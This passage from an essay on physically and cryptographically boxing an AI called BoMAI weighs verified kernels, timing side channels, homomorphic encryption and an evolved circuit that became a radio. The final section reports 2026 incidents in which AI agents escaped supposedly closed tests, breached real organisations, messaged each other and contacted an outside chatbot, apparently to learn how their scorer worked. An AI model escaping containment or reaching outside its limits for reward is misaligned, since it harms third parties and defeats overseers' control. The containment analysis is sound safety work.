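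Better software couldn't fully solve the problem either. Heiser (2018) reported measurements on five processors, each of which had at least one timing channel that the operating system could not close. On Intel's Sandy Bridge, for example, the available defences cut one channel's capacity by 99% but had no effect on another. *Time Protection* (2018) argued that operating systems should isolate programs in time as carefully as they isolate them in memory, with guarantees comparable to seL4's existing proofs as an ultimate aim. Sison (2026) reports that researchers have since been adding the requirements for this to seL4's proofs. This work still needs processors that provide a way to clear the traces, which the ones in the earlier tests lacked.

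These flaws probably matter less for BoMAI than for a shared computer. Timing channels inside a processor carry information from one program to another, but BoMAI's computer has no second, untrusted program connected to the outside. The operator can see how long each answer takes, but is supposed to see the answers anyway.

BoMAI needs the operating system mainly to stop its own program from altering the stored rewards, including the zeros that follow an early exit. This requires integrity, and *What the Proofs Assume* notes that seL4's proofs of integrity and correct behaviour don't need the doubtful assumption about channels. BoMAI therefore relies mainly on the stronger part of the verification.

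seL4 is a kernel rather than a complete operating system, so the builders would still need additional code for the screen and the laser detectors. If any device can write directly to memory, they would have to verify its driver or put a verified component in between. seL4's developers warn that not every property holds on every processor and configuration, so the builders would have to choose a version that the proofs cover.

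None of these proofs covers the computer's hum, heat or magnetic field, so the walls have to stop those, however good the software is.

### A cryptographic box

Contributors to LessWrong have suggested hiding an AI's work from the computer it runs on by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Simple addition shows how a computer can work on data it can't read. Suppose a person wants a stranger to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. The person adds a secret 700 to the first and a secret 400 to the second, then hands over 712 and 430. The stranger returns 1,142, and the person subtracts 1,100 to get 42. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much more complicated mathematics to do the same for any calculation, including, in principle, running an AI.

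The computer would then carry out the same operations in the same order whatever the AI was computing, so their timing would reveal nothing. The data would look random to anyone without the key. This would make it harder for the AI to send signals through the hardware, because it couldn't control what the circuits do in any recognisable way.

It would also be very slow. If encryption multiplied the work by 1,000 (an invented figure), an eight-hour calculation would take 333 days. A computer powerful enough to finish within one episode would give off far more heat than the room could absorb.

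Someone also has to decrypt the answer, and in BoMAI's room this happens at every step. Encryption would protect the calculation between steps, but the text on the screen would be as persuasive as before, and the operator could still send a signal out by stamping on the floor. A cryptographic box is therefore better suited to an AI whose answer another program can check than to one whose answer a person must judge. If the AI had to prove a theorem, for instance, a simple program could check the proof while it was still encrypted, and people would see only whether the check succeeded.

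### The circuit that became a radio

A system can use a path its designers didn't account for without understanding physics. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer tried to evolve an electronic circuit. It generated random designs, tested each one on a real circuit board, kept those with the best scores and combined them to make new ones.

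The aim was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. The board had ten transistors and none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the rate. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so the scoring rule also gave some credit for any strong output, even noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target rate.

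Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, and the signals were stable enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The board's wiring served as an aerial. Nobody had put a radio receiver among the parts or mentioned radio waves in the task description.

One of the working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. In earlier experiments, some circuits had come to depend on the instrument measuring them. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of search may exploit any physical property that can affect the circuit's behavior.

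They also explain why a simulation wouldn't have produced the radio. People who write a simulation include only the parts of the surroundings they consider relevant, so a simulated circuit can't respond to anything they left out. Testing an AI in a simulation of BoMAI's room would have the same weakness. The simulation would contain only the channels the builders knew about, and an AI that used only those channels in the simulation might find another in the real room.

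The experiment is only partly comparable to BoMAI. The circuits received a signal but never sent one, and nobody had tried to shield them. Bird and Layzell had deliberately relaxed the rules that make ordinary electronics predictable, and the search could rewire the board and measure the result thousands of times. BoMAI can't rewire its computer, and it chooses actions by planning with a world-model instead of by trial and error on hardware. A neural network trained in the room would be closer to the circuits, since training reinforces whatever earns reward, even if nobody understands why it works.

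The radio shows that incoming signals need as much attention as outgoing ones. During the same test, a signal from outside reached the circuit and raised its score, and the scoring rule couldn't distinguish this from success.

### Test environments that were not closed

In 2026, several AI systems reached beyond test environments that their developers had thought were closed. In August, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the test was not isolated from the internet as presumed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

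Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that had no working boundary separating them from the outside world, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run because an agent had got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

Unlike BoMAI's room, these environments were all software barriers on computers with network connections, and breaking through them required no undiscovered physics. The incidents are therefore little evidence about whether concrete and vacuum can block a signal. They are better evidence about builders, because experienced teams believed they had closed off a system when they hadn't. The mistake in the misconfigured tests, which dated back to April, went unnoticed for months.

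METR judged that the agents in the July attack seemed to be reaching outside mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, they crossed the boundary for the sake of their score inside it, which is the incentive that BoMAI's room is supposed to remove.
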